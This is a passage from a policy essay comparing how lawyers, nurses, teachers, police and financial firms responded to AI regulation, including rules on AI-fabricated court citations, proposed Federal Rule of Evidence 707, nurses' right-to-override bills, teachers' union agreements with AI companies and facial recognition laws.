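Florida has since moved closer to the rule that the Fifth Circuit rejected. A 2026 change to the state's court rules requires filings to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Florida rule doesn't need to define AI because it applies however the lawyer found the case, so it would also apply to a lawyer who copied a bad citation from a colleague. California took a more general approach in its 2026 statute, which bars lawyers from handing core legal work entirely to AI.

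Individual judges can act on their own. In 2023 a federal trial judge in Dallas became the first to require a certificate on AI through a standing order, which is a set of instructions for everyone who appears before that judge. A judge in Philadelphia soon ordered lawyers to disclose any use of AI and to certify that they had checked every citation. Judges told Law360 in 2024 that such orders could educate lawyers and people without lawyers about the risks of AI and make its use more transparent.

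The orders differ, so a lawyer who works in several courts has to look up what each judge wants. A single rule would save that work and be easier to obey. Disclosure also does not show whether the citations are real, and a careful lawyer who discloses AI use may attract suspicion that a careless one avoids by keeping quiet. Pemberton (2026) reports in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* that three judges discussed where disclosure rules fall short at a 2026 conference held by the legal software company Everlaw. Everlaw sells AI tools to lawyers, so it has a commercial reason to publicise such doubts.

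Judges make the same mistakes as lawyers. A federal judge in New Jersey, Julien Neals, blamed an intern's use of AI for a flawed opinion and banned AI from chambers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). In the Georgia case in Charlotin's database, the state supreme court threw out a trial court's order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. The proposed Fifth Circuit certificate would have applied only to people who file documents, leaving out judges who write opinions.

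### Machine-generated evidence and proposed Rule 707

AI also reaches courts as evidence. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert witness may testify only if the judge finds it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. If an expert relies on AI, the judge examines the AI too. In a 2024 New York case under similar principles, an expert had cross-checked a damages estimate with Microsoft Copilot but could not remember the prompt. The court put the same question to Copilot several times, got a different figure each time, and rejected the expert's estimate.

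The gap appears when nobody calls an expert. A police officer can run a face-recognition search and tell the jury that the program found a match, without knowing how the program works or how often it is wrong. Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply, because the officer is not giving an expert opinion. The officer only has to show that the printout is what it appears to be, which is much easier.

As first published in August 2025, proposed Rule 707 would extend the four tests in Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, whenever the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. It would exempt "simple scientific instruments" such as thermometers.

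The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules wrote the draft. Five of its nine members are judges, two are lawyers in private practice, one is a federal public defender and one represents the Justice Department. The committee voted 8–1 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department opposed, according to the law firm Proskauer.

### How lawyers divided over the rule

The comment period closed on February 16, 2026. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, summarised 59 comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Three supported the rule outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Thirteen people also testified at two hearings, where plaintiffs' and defence lawyers sometimes raised similar concerns, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

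The plaintiffs' lawyers' association AAJ (2026) accepted that a rule on machine learning might be necessary but wanted the committee to stop and redraft. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, opposed the draft, as did the free-market Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which thought the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. The criminal defence lawyers' association, NACDL (2026), also objected to the text, although its members often face such evidence in court. The second column of the table is an interpretation of each group's interest.

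| Commenter | Who usually offers the AI evidence in its cases | Position | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | It does | Opposed | No proven need, vague terms, existing rules are enough |
| Federal public defenders | The other side | Supported | Police and other witnesses already present output they can't explain |
| NACDL | The other side | Opposed as written | It would encourage trials without experts, and it has no duty to disclose evidence early |
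| American Civil Liberties Union | The other side | Supported with a change | Only an expert can show that a tool is reliable |
| AAJ | Either side | Pause and redraft | It would cover routine evidence and cause extra hearings |
| Lawyers for Civil Justice | Either side | Opposed | Too permissive, since an expert should be the default |
| New York City Bar Association | Either side | Supported with changes | Juries may accept AI output uncritically |

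Lawyers' interests explain their positions well in criminal cases. Prosecutors offer most of the AI evidence and opposed a reliability test for it, while public defenders wanted one. Interests explain positions less well in civil cases, because plaintiffs and companies may each offer such evidence in one case and oppose it in another. Plaintiffs' lawyers have the burden of proof and often pay for experts themselves, which may be why several of them stressed cost. Companies would gain from a strict requirement to call an expert, because a plaintiff who couldn't afford one couldn't use the evidence.

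Academics also disagreed. Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who had the original idea for the rule, defended it at length, as did the retired federal judge Paul Grimm and the researcher Maura Grossman. Students at Syracuse University's law school opposed it, fearing it would make it easy to admit a chatbot's written opinion. Jeffrey Fazio, a lawyer developing a platform for verifying AI output, supported the rule, arguing that it would reward vendors who invest in verification.

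The Justice Department's claim that existing rules were enough resembles the lawyers' argument against the Fifth Circuit certificate, but it is much weaker because lawyers already had an explicit duty to check their citations, while no federal rule requires AI output to be reliable when no expert presents it. The department pointed to the rules on authenticity, unfair prejudice and the judge's control of the trial. Capra replied that authenticity has a low standard of proof, that courts weigh prejudice on the assumption that the evidence is true, and that judges had not excluded unreliable evidence in any of 25 recorded uses of their control over the trial.

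Many practitioners misread the draft. Some thought it covered emails, or even their own comment letters, and one plaintiffs' lawyer worried about fetal heart monitors and dashcam videos. Capra repeatedly pointed out that the rule applied only to output equivalent to an expert's opinion. Others believed it would make AI evidence easier to admit, when it would have added a test that doesn't exist now. These were lawyers commenting on evidence law, so their errors suggest that users don't always understand the rules for their own work. But their confusion was useful evidence about the wording, because if experienced trial lawyers misread a draft, some judges and opponents would misread the final rule.

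### The redraft and the delay

The committee met on May 7, 2026 and rewrote the rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the new text, which refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence and defines the term. The new text ordinarily requires an expert, but lets a judge accept other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances. A party must also give the other side reasonable notice of the evidence. The committee removed the exemption for simple instruments and added one for facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof.

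Commenters had asked for nearly all of these changes, including a stronger role for experts, so they had a large influence on the text. Most of the changes would also strengthen oversight. Notice, for example, would give a defendant time to find someone who can test the software.

The committee did not send the new draft out for comment, and in June its parent committee agreed to more study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (May 2026) reported that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The ABA opposed the rule as redundant, according to the website LexVisio (2026). Before the committee's October symposium on AI evidence, LCJ asked in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether the rule was necessary and how it could stay workable for companies. By November officials were moving toward shelving the project, according to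 Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

This outcome is odd because, among the commenters who addressed timing, 24 thought the courts needed a rule now and 12 thought it was too early. Delay does not hurt prosecutors, because they can keep presenting AI matches through officers who only ran the program. A defendant who wants to challenge a match has to find an expert and often needs the court to pay for one.

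A separate draft, Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes, which are realistic AI fakes of sound or video. Whoever challenged a recording would first need enough evidence for a jury to find it fake. The side offering it would then have to show that it was more likely genuine than not. The case for waiting is better here, because only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced such a challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The committee has prepared the text but not approved it.

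### The English response

English judges considered invented citations in two cases in June 2025, in a judgment known as Ayinde. In one, a barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five decisions that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on the client's own legal research, and 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that lawyers who put false material before a court could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation.

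The English judges also concluded that guidance alone was not enough, and asked the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms to take practical measures. A year earlier, the Fifth Circuit had decided that a reminder would be sufficient.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, set up a working group on AI in January 2025. The group's eight members include two judges, a solicitor, a barrister, and one representative each from the professional bodies for barristers and solicitors, according to the council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. Lawyers were therefore drafting the rules for their own profession, much as they do in the United States.

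The Civil Justice Council published its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, in February 2026. Its key proposal, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, is that lawyers should have to declare that AI did not generate the content of a trial witness statement. Whittaker explains in *Court documents and AI* that the need for a declaration would depend on whether AI had generated evidence for the court to rely on. Uses such as transcription and spell checking would not need one. For written arguments, the Council suggested that lawyers' existing duties may be enough, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

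The English proposal asks for a declaration about AI use in witness evidence. A declaration is most useful there because errors are hardest to catch. An opponent can look up a citation in minutes but cannot look up what a witness remembers, so if AI makes a hesitant account sound confident, the other side may never find out. The proposal gives less protection against invented citations, even though the Ayinde judgment was about written arguments and the judges had wanted more than guidance to prevent such citations.

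The consultation closed on April 14. The law firm Weightmans (2026) wrote that the council's direction should reassure insurers and lawyers who use AI. The council had not published its final report by mid-November.

### Which duties lawyers accepted

Lawyers accepted duties that restate what they already owed, such as checking citations and keeping information confidential, even when the billing rule cost them money. They were much less willing to accept new procedures for proving that they had met those duties. They objected most strongly to the certificate and to orders that single out AI, and Florida's experience suggests that the wording was part of the problem. The Justice Department went further and resisted a test of the evidence itself.

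The convenience view explains this only in part. Most of the rules lawyers turned down would have taken little time, and some would have added little oversight. The protection view explains even less, because none of these rules keeps AI away from the public, as the ban on unauthorised legal practice does. Lawyers also opposed the certificate, although it would have burdened people without lawyers.

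Unlike doctors, lawyers asked vendors for hardly anything. The database lists a research product made for lawyers as the tool in three of the 18 lawyers' cases in the May sample. These products are supposed to draw their answers from real legal documents, but they gave false or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time in a study published in 2025, according to UNC Law Library. The study tested 2024 versions, and newer ones are probably better. Courts can't regulate the companies that make these products, but bar associations could ask legislators to require the companies to publish error rates. Roth came closest to such a request in the comments on Rule 707, suggesting that judges consider whether a developer has let independent researchers test its system.

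## Nurses, teachers, police and financial firms compared

Most lawyers choose their own AI tools, and a lawyer who files an invented citation is soon embarrassed by it. Nurses, however, often have to use software that their hospital bought, and an error in a police search can lead to the arrest of a stranger. Comparing nurses, teachers, police and financial firms should show whether professional users' views on AI rules depend on who chooses the tool and who is hurt by its errors.

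Nurses rarely choose their AI tools, and their patients suffer most from the errors. School districts buy some of the AI that teachers use, and many teachers find the rest themselves. Pupils are the most likely to be harmed. Police departments choose their own software, and its mistakes harm suspects. Financial firms also choose their own, and its mistakes can cost customers money.

The four views of professional influence lead to different predictions:

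- If users make rules better, all four groups should ask for checks that catch errors, including in their own work.
- If users put convenience first, police and financial firms should resist duties, because they get the savings and would pay for the checking. Nurses should ask for strict duties, because the hospital would pay. Interest in oversight should be weakest where the injured person is least able to complain, which points to the police.
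- If professions mainly protect their work, nurses and teachers should campaign hardest, and against AI that could replace them.
- If employers and vendors matter more, nurses should lose when hospitals oppose them, and a teachers' union that takes AI companies' money should ask less of those companies.

### What nurses report

In early 2024 National Nurses United surveyed its members about AI at work, and more than 2,300 registered nurses replied. Sixty percent disagreed with a statement that they trusted their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI.

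Half said that their employer used software to score patients' acuity, meaning how ill or fragile they are, and to predict how many hours of nursing they would need. Of those nurses, 69% said the scores did not match their own assessments. About 12% worked with computer-generated handoffs, the reports passed from one nurse to the next when a patient changes hands, and 48% of that group, only about 130 people, said the reports did not match their assessments. Jeff Breslin, a union officer, had seen handoffs that did not mention that a patient had Covid-19.

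A mismatch doesn't show who was right, since clinicians sometimes reject correct recommendations, as in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues. The union also chose the questions, and its members have a direct interest in acuity scores because a low score can justify a smaller staff. Patients with too few nurses share that interest.

Nurses' answers about overriding the software are harder to dismiss, because they describe what the software allows. Where hospitals used software to predict a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement. Where devices captured images or sound to rate things like pain or wounds, 29% said they could not correct the result. A hospital that locks a score cannot learn from nurses' corrections, the kind of practical knowledge that should make users' advice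 valuable.

Nurses who use AI may trust it more than those who don't. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, an article on Nurse.org, reports a 2026 survey in which 53% of nurses who use AI trusted it for patient care, compared with 12% of those who don't. Using AI may have increased their trust, or nurses who already trusted it may have been more willing to use it.

Employers also use AI to monitor nurses, a problem that doctors who buy AI scribes do not have. In *Kaiser nurses say AI, workplace surveillance are making their jobs*, Johnson (2026) reports that nurses who answer advice calls at Kaiser Permanente complain that AI and surveillance threaten their duty of care. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026), Johnson describes a Kaiser worker, Nicolle Pillion, whose hoarse voice makes it hard for her to satisfy software that scores her empathy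 on patients' calls.

### The right to override

National Nurses United responded to its survey by calling for an immediate pause on introducing AI in health care. Its more specific request is for a legal right to override the software, which the California nurses were already seeking before ChatGPT existed. *CA AB858*, a 2021 California bill, would have barred hospitals from retaliating against staff who asked to override health technology. The legislature passed it, but it did not become law.

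The union tried again in 2026 with AB 2575, which Governor Newsom vetoed. In April, the bill had three main parts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 2575* (2026).

First, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices would have had to give staff written facts about each AI tool used in patient care, including its intended patients, inputs, training data, testing and known risks. The list closely resembles the contents of the federal model cards that HHS was then proposing to drop. The duty would have fallen on hospitals, not vendors, and hospitals would have had less information to give staff once vendors stopped supplying the cards.

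Second, employers could not have punished a worker for overriding the software or for relying on it.

Third, a hospital or vendor sued by a patient could not have argued that a nurse's failure to override a wrong output ended its own liability. A jury could still have assigned the nurse part of the blame.

The third part does best on the test for oversight, because it would have kept the people who can repair or switch off the software responsible for it. The second part is mixed, because protecting nurses who override the software makes it easier for them to stop an error, but protecting those who rely on it could make them less worried about accepting one. The committee proposed stating that nurses must still meet the standard of care, which limits that risk.

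The April text required 90 days' notice before a material change in how a tool works, so a hospital might have had to wait three months to fix a faulty sepsis alert.

The committee proposed many concessions to the bill's critics. It limited the bill to software that informs clinical decisions, after the trade group TechNet complained that the original covered scheduling and note-taking tools. It removed the duty to inform patients, and it protected workers only from punishment based "solely" on overriding or relying on the software. A hospital that disciplined a nurse for both an override and late paperwork could have argued that the override was not the only reason.

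Hospitals still opposed the bill. The California Hospital Association's August letter, *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), argues that clinicians already keep full oversight of AI. The association's spokesman, David Simon, told Capitol Weekly that a clinician who overrode the software would be protected from remedial action even if the override harmed a patient. The bill's author, Liz Ortega, replied that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care. The April text better supports Ortega's position, since a hospital could still act against a nurse for careless treatment, though it might have had to prove that carelessness was the reason for its action.

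Newsom's objection to the Labor Commissioner's role does not explain why he rejected the part on liability. The commissioner would not have handled liability, and according to Nonalgorithmic, Newsom's message did not discuss it. He also vetoed SB 903, the bill on AI in psychotherapy sponsored by therapists' associations, objecting that its restrictions were too broad.

### Doctors and nurses on the same bill

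AB 2575 is a better test of choice than a comparison between sectors, because doctors and nurses in California use many of the same tools on the same patients. The committee lists the California Medical Association and the state's radiologists and pathologists as opponents. The medical association joined hospitals and the chamber of commerce in warning that the bill would overwhelm clinicians with unworkable disclosure requirements. It also opposed AB 1979, the bill on professional judgement that Newsom signed, according to the committee's analysis of that bill.

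Many doctors own or help to run the practices that would have had to make the disclosures. The medical association opposed the disclosure bill, though it had sponsored SB 1120, an AI rule that binds health insurers rather than its members. That fits the convenience view well. It doesn't follow that nurses care more than doctors about errors, because most nurses are employees and would have borne almost none of the disclosure bill's costs.

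The California affiliate of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which represents nurses as well as teachers, supported AB 2575.

### Where nurses have won

Newsom's veto of the nurses' bill was an exception in a good year for Californian unions, which won seven of the nine AI bills on their list, according to Johnson. Labour leaders had told him that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president, a threat that few doctors or lawyers who write to an agency can make. Both of the listed bills he vetoed were meant to protect health workers, which suggests that hospitals had more influence over him than other employers did, though the clinical subject may have made him more cautious.

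Elsewhere, the right to override AI is still mostly a proposal. The *Right to Override Act*, which Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress in October 2025 with the nurses' union's endorsement, would protect health professionals who override AI. Illinois bill *HB4804* would require hospitals to train nurses in a tool's known failures and show them the main factors behind each recommendation. It would also bar staffing, triage and discharge decisions that rely on AI alone. Washington State has passed a narrower law that reserves nursing titles for licensed people.

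Nurses can also bargain directly with their employer. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won protections on AI in a new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). A contract covers only one employer, but it doesn't need a governor's signature, and the two sides can choose who settles disputes about clinical judgement.

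### Teachers and the AI companies' money

In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged $23 million over five years to train teachers with the American Federation of Teachers (Klein, 2025, *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI*). The money funded a new National Academy for AI Instruction in New York City, which aims to train 400,000 teachers. OpenAI promised $10 million of the total, including $2 million in services such as computing and engineering support.

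The sum is small for a union of nearly 1.9 million members, at about $2.40 per member a year. But the companies also got access to teachers, who might use and recommend their products. A union that opposed AI in schools would have been an unlikely partner for them.

The AFT did not oppose AI before the deal. In its 2024 guidance, the union put pupils' safety and privacy first and called for educators to keep control of teaching. After the launch, it told members in an email that there were "legitimate concerns" about technology companies' role, that educators had helped design the curriculum, and that the union was demanding privacy and transparency. It also blamed the urgency of the training on the Trump administration's hostility to public education and its attempt to block AI regulation for a decade.

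The academy uses teachers to train other teachers, with limited support from the companies, according to Education Week (2026). In a separate Education Week article that May, the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, said that the companies had kept their promise not to influence the curriculum but had been slower to accept the academy's safety and privacy standards, because they would have to change their products. That month she also set out a ten-point plan for teaching in a speech, *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on* (2026).

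On September 9, 2026, Microsoft became the first company to accept the standards, in a 30-page agreement. The AFT said the deal built on New York City schools' ban on screens and AI. Anthropic had signed by November 10, according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026). In September the union was also still negotiating with OpenAI.

### How the teachers' agreement works

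The text of the agreement, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), binds any AI company that serves the academy. It defines student data broadly enough to include a pupil's prompts, the AI's answers and any memory that the software keeps of the pupil. To extend the protections to schools:

1. The company sets up a simple process through which any school district can ask for the standard.
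2. It makes the protections available within 90 days of the agreement taking effect.
3. The district and the company write the terms into the district's own contract, in the standard's wording or another form.

According to Fortune (2026), the protections become legally enforceable for a district only after the third step. Enforceability makes them stronger than a promise, and Weingarten had told Education Week that anything short of enforceable provisions was "simply a wish list". Unlike a law, however, they don't cover a district that never asks for them. Small districts with no lawyer or technology officer are probably the least likely to ask.

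According to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* (2026), the children's advocacy group Fairplay praised the unions but argued that Congress and the states should have acted first. It also raised the more basic question of whether schools should use AI products at all. A union and AI companies are unlikely to agree that schools shouldn't. Under the agreement, the companies also get a "seal of excellence", which should help them sell to schools.

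According to Fortune, the agreement gives districts control over how AI products handle student data. Strict limits on who can see an essay would not help anyone notice that an AI tool had wrongly failed it. A teacher might notice, but the agreement binds AI companies, not teachers, so it would not require teachers to check a grade or tell parents that software had suggested it. Six in ten teachers now use AI in their work, mostly for lesson plans and administration.

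The AFT's funders did not silence it with their money. The union pressed them for terms they were reluctant to accept, and two of them gave way. *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), the union's September column, urged officials to make safety as important as innovation, and Weingarten hoped that the agreement's safeguards would one day become law. The money may still have influenced what the union treated as settled. Because the academy exists to teach teachers to use AI, the union was negotiating over the conditions of that use, while nurses, who had no such partnership, asked for a pause.

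### Police and facial recognition

Police use facial recognition to compare a picture, often from a security camera, with a database of known faces. A wrong match wastes some of the officers' time, but it can also lead to the arrest of an innocent person. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a theft he did not commit, after software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a shop's video. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed not to arrest people on a facial recognition result alone.

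Virginia banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021 unless the legislature expressly authorised it. Some police officials then asked the governor to slow the ban, arguing that it was too broad and had not been properly vetted, according to the Associated Press' *Virginia lawmakers ban police use of facial recognition*. John Jones, who ran the Virginia Sheriffs' Association, called the technology "a way to catch bad guys".

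Legislators voted to lift the ban eight months after it took effect, according to the Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022). The new law lets police use facial recognition for listed purposes, such as identifying someone they reasonably suspect of a crime. The American Civil Liberties Union's Virginia branch, the national criminal defence lawyers' association and others had opposed the change in a joint letter, arguing that police use such technology disproportionately in Black and Brown communities (ACLU of Virginia, *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State*, 2022).

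The police got the law they wanted, but they were not the only reason it passed. Republicans had won control of Virginia's House of Delegates in November 2021, between the two votes. The Security Industry Association, the vendors' trade group, also welcomed the law. Its *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) reports that majorities of both parties in both chambers supported it, including every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus. It calls the law the most stringent in the country on the use of the technology. That is a vendor group's description, but the law does contain real limits. For example, a match can't help establish probable cause for a warrant. Alabama set a similar limit on arrests the same spring.

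Virginia also requires software to score at least 98% for true positives in federal tests, according to Plural Policy's *SB 741* (2022). A true-positive rate applies only to searches where the right person is in the database, so software that meets this standard can still produce many wrong leads. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, the right person is in the database in 600 of them, and the software always offers its closest match. It would find the right person 588 times and name somebody innocent in the other 412 searches, so about 41% of the leads would be wrong. Software that offers no name when the match is weak would do better, but the 98% figure doesn't show by how much.

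New Orleans similarly banned facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, at the request of the mayor and the police, the city council let police use it to investigate violent crime. Politico later examined the first 15 searches carried out under the new rules. Nine found no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. In 2025 The Washington Post reported that a private camera network had been sending officers live facial recognition alerts, outside the process the council had set up. The police chief paused the alerts. Some officers had bypassed the rules even after they were loosened, much as some health workers used AI tools that their employers had not approved.

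### AI-written police reports

Police departments also buy software that drafts reports from body camera audio. An error in such a report can do great harm because most US criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, so the officer may never face questions about it in court.

The best-known product, Axon's Draft One, did not keep its original draft after the officer had edited it. According to a 2025 investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an Axon employee said that keeping drafts would create extra disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. This is a clear case of a vendor designing a product for its customers' convenience. Without the first draft, a defence lawyer can't tell whether a false statement came from the officer or the software.

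Utah and California passed laws in 2025 on police reports written with generative AI. In Utah, the report must carry a disclaimer, and the officer must certify its accuracy. California's SB 524 requires the department to keep the first draft for as long as the final report, and to record who used the software and which footage it drew on. The officer must also sign to confirm having reviewed the report.

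The officer's signature resembles the certificate that lawyers persuaded the Fifth Circuit to drop. Keeping the draft helps oversight more, because anyone who doubts a sentence can compare the draft with the recording. In Washington State, doctors' associations successfully argued that patients had no right to the equivalent recording of a consultation. Defendants, however, have legal rights to evidence and defence lawyers who are paid to use them, which may explain why records matter more to legislators in criminal justice.

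Prosecutors depend on police reports but do not choose the software used to write them, and some have been stricter about AI than the police departments that buy the software. In 2024 the prosecutor's office for King County, which includes Seattle, told police it would not accept reports written with AI because it feared officers would miss errors in them.

### Financial firms and the SEC

In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers that use AI or similar technology to deal with investors. It aimed to stop firms from influencing investors in ways that benefit the firm at investors' expense, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). Firms would have had to find such conflicts of interest and eliminate them or neutralise their effect, rather than only tell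 customers about them.

Software can harm customers here without making an error. Suppose a trading app earns $1 whenever a customer trades, and its software learns which alert leads each customer to make one extra trade a month. If the average customer loses $3 on that trade, a million customers lose $3 million a month and the firm gains $1 million. Testing for accuracy would find nothing wrong, because the software did what the firm wanted. The test for oversight therefore has to cover what happens to harmful outputs as well as wrong ones.

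Trade associations for fund managers and brokers asked the SEC to withdraw the proposal. They had a good argument about scope, because the SEC's definition of the technology was broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets and forecasting models. They also argued that firms already had to act in their customers' interests, much as lawyers had told the Fifth Circuit. The Insured Retirement Institute, whose members sell retirement products, objected to "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens" and pressed for withdrawal or major revision, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

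The firms seem to have had some influence before the 2024 election. By the middle of that year, the SEC's agenda listed a plan to issue a revised proposal, but the agency never issued one. On June 12, 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the proposed rule along with 13 others, according to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025). ACA Global's *SEC Withdraws 14 Rule Proposals from Its Agenda* reports that the SEC gave no reasons, and Proskauer reports that most observers had already doubted that the new commission would adopt the proposals. The firms' letters therefore probably explain the planned revision better than the withdrawal. To regulate the same conflicts, the SEC would have to issue a new proposal.

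Banking groups have since asked for relief elsewhere, including in Colorado, where they wanted more time to comply with the state's AI rules.

These requests come from firms, and regulators rarely hear from the staff who use the software. Bank clerks have about as little choice of software as nurses do. But few US finance workers belong to a union, so nobody regularly asks regulators to give bank employees the right to overrule a credit score, as nurses ask to overrule an acuity score.

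### Which predictions fail

The table sets out the record for the four groups.

| Group | Who chooses the tool | Who is hurt when it errs | Main requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' unions | The hospital | Patients, and nurses who get the blame | A pause, a right to override, facts about each tool | California protected clinical judgement but vetoed protection from retaliation. Some gains by contract |
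| Teachers' unions | Districts and individual teachers | Pupils | Enforceable duties on AI companies, and eventually a law | Microsoft and Anthropic signed, but each district has to ask for the terms |
| Police | The police department | Suspects and defendants | An end to broad bans on facial recognition | Virginia and New Orleans loosened their rules. Utah and California added duties on AI-written reports |
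| Financial firms | The firm | Customers, even when the software works as intended | Withdrawal of the SEC's proposal, more time in Colorado | The SEC withdrew the proposal. Colorado's start date still stood in late November |

These cases contradict the prediction that all users will ask for checks on their own work. Police officials and financial firms mostly asked for fewer restrictions, although both could use their records to find out how often their tools do harm. Nurses' and teachers' unions did ask for oversight, but the burden would fall mainly on hospitals and AI companies.

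The convenience view correctly predicts most of the requests, since groups that choose their own tools resisted rules, while groups whose tools are chosen for them wanted more. In all four sectors the main victims are people other than the user, so who is harmed can't explain why nurses and police want such different things. It may have more effect on the results, because defendants have lawyers and most patients don't.

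The protection view fails for teachers. Their union is helping to train 400,000 of them to use AI, so it does not appear to be trying to keep AI out of the classroom. The view fits nurses better, because their complaints about acuity scores are partly about staffing.

The public record also contradicts the idea that vendors' money would keep a union quiet. Nurses won AB 1979 although hospitals, doctors and technology companies opposed it. But the law only requires employers to take "reasonable steps", and the stronger bill failed. Employers and vendors did not always win, but they did best against the rules that would have cost them most.

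Four groups are too few to separate the effect of choosing a tool from the effect of being an employer. Police departments and financial firms are employers, while nurses' and teachers' unions represent employees. California's doctors are the most useful exception, because many are both clinicians and employers, and their association took the employers' side on AB 2575.
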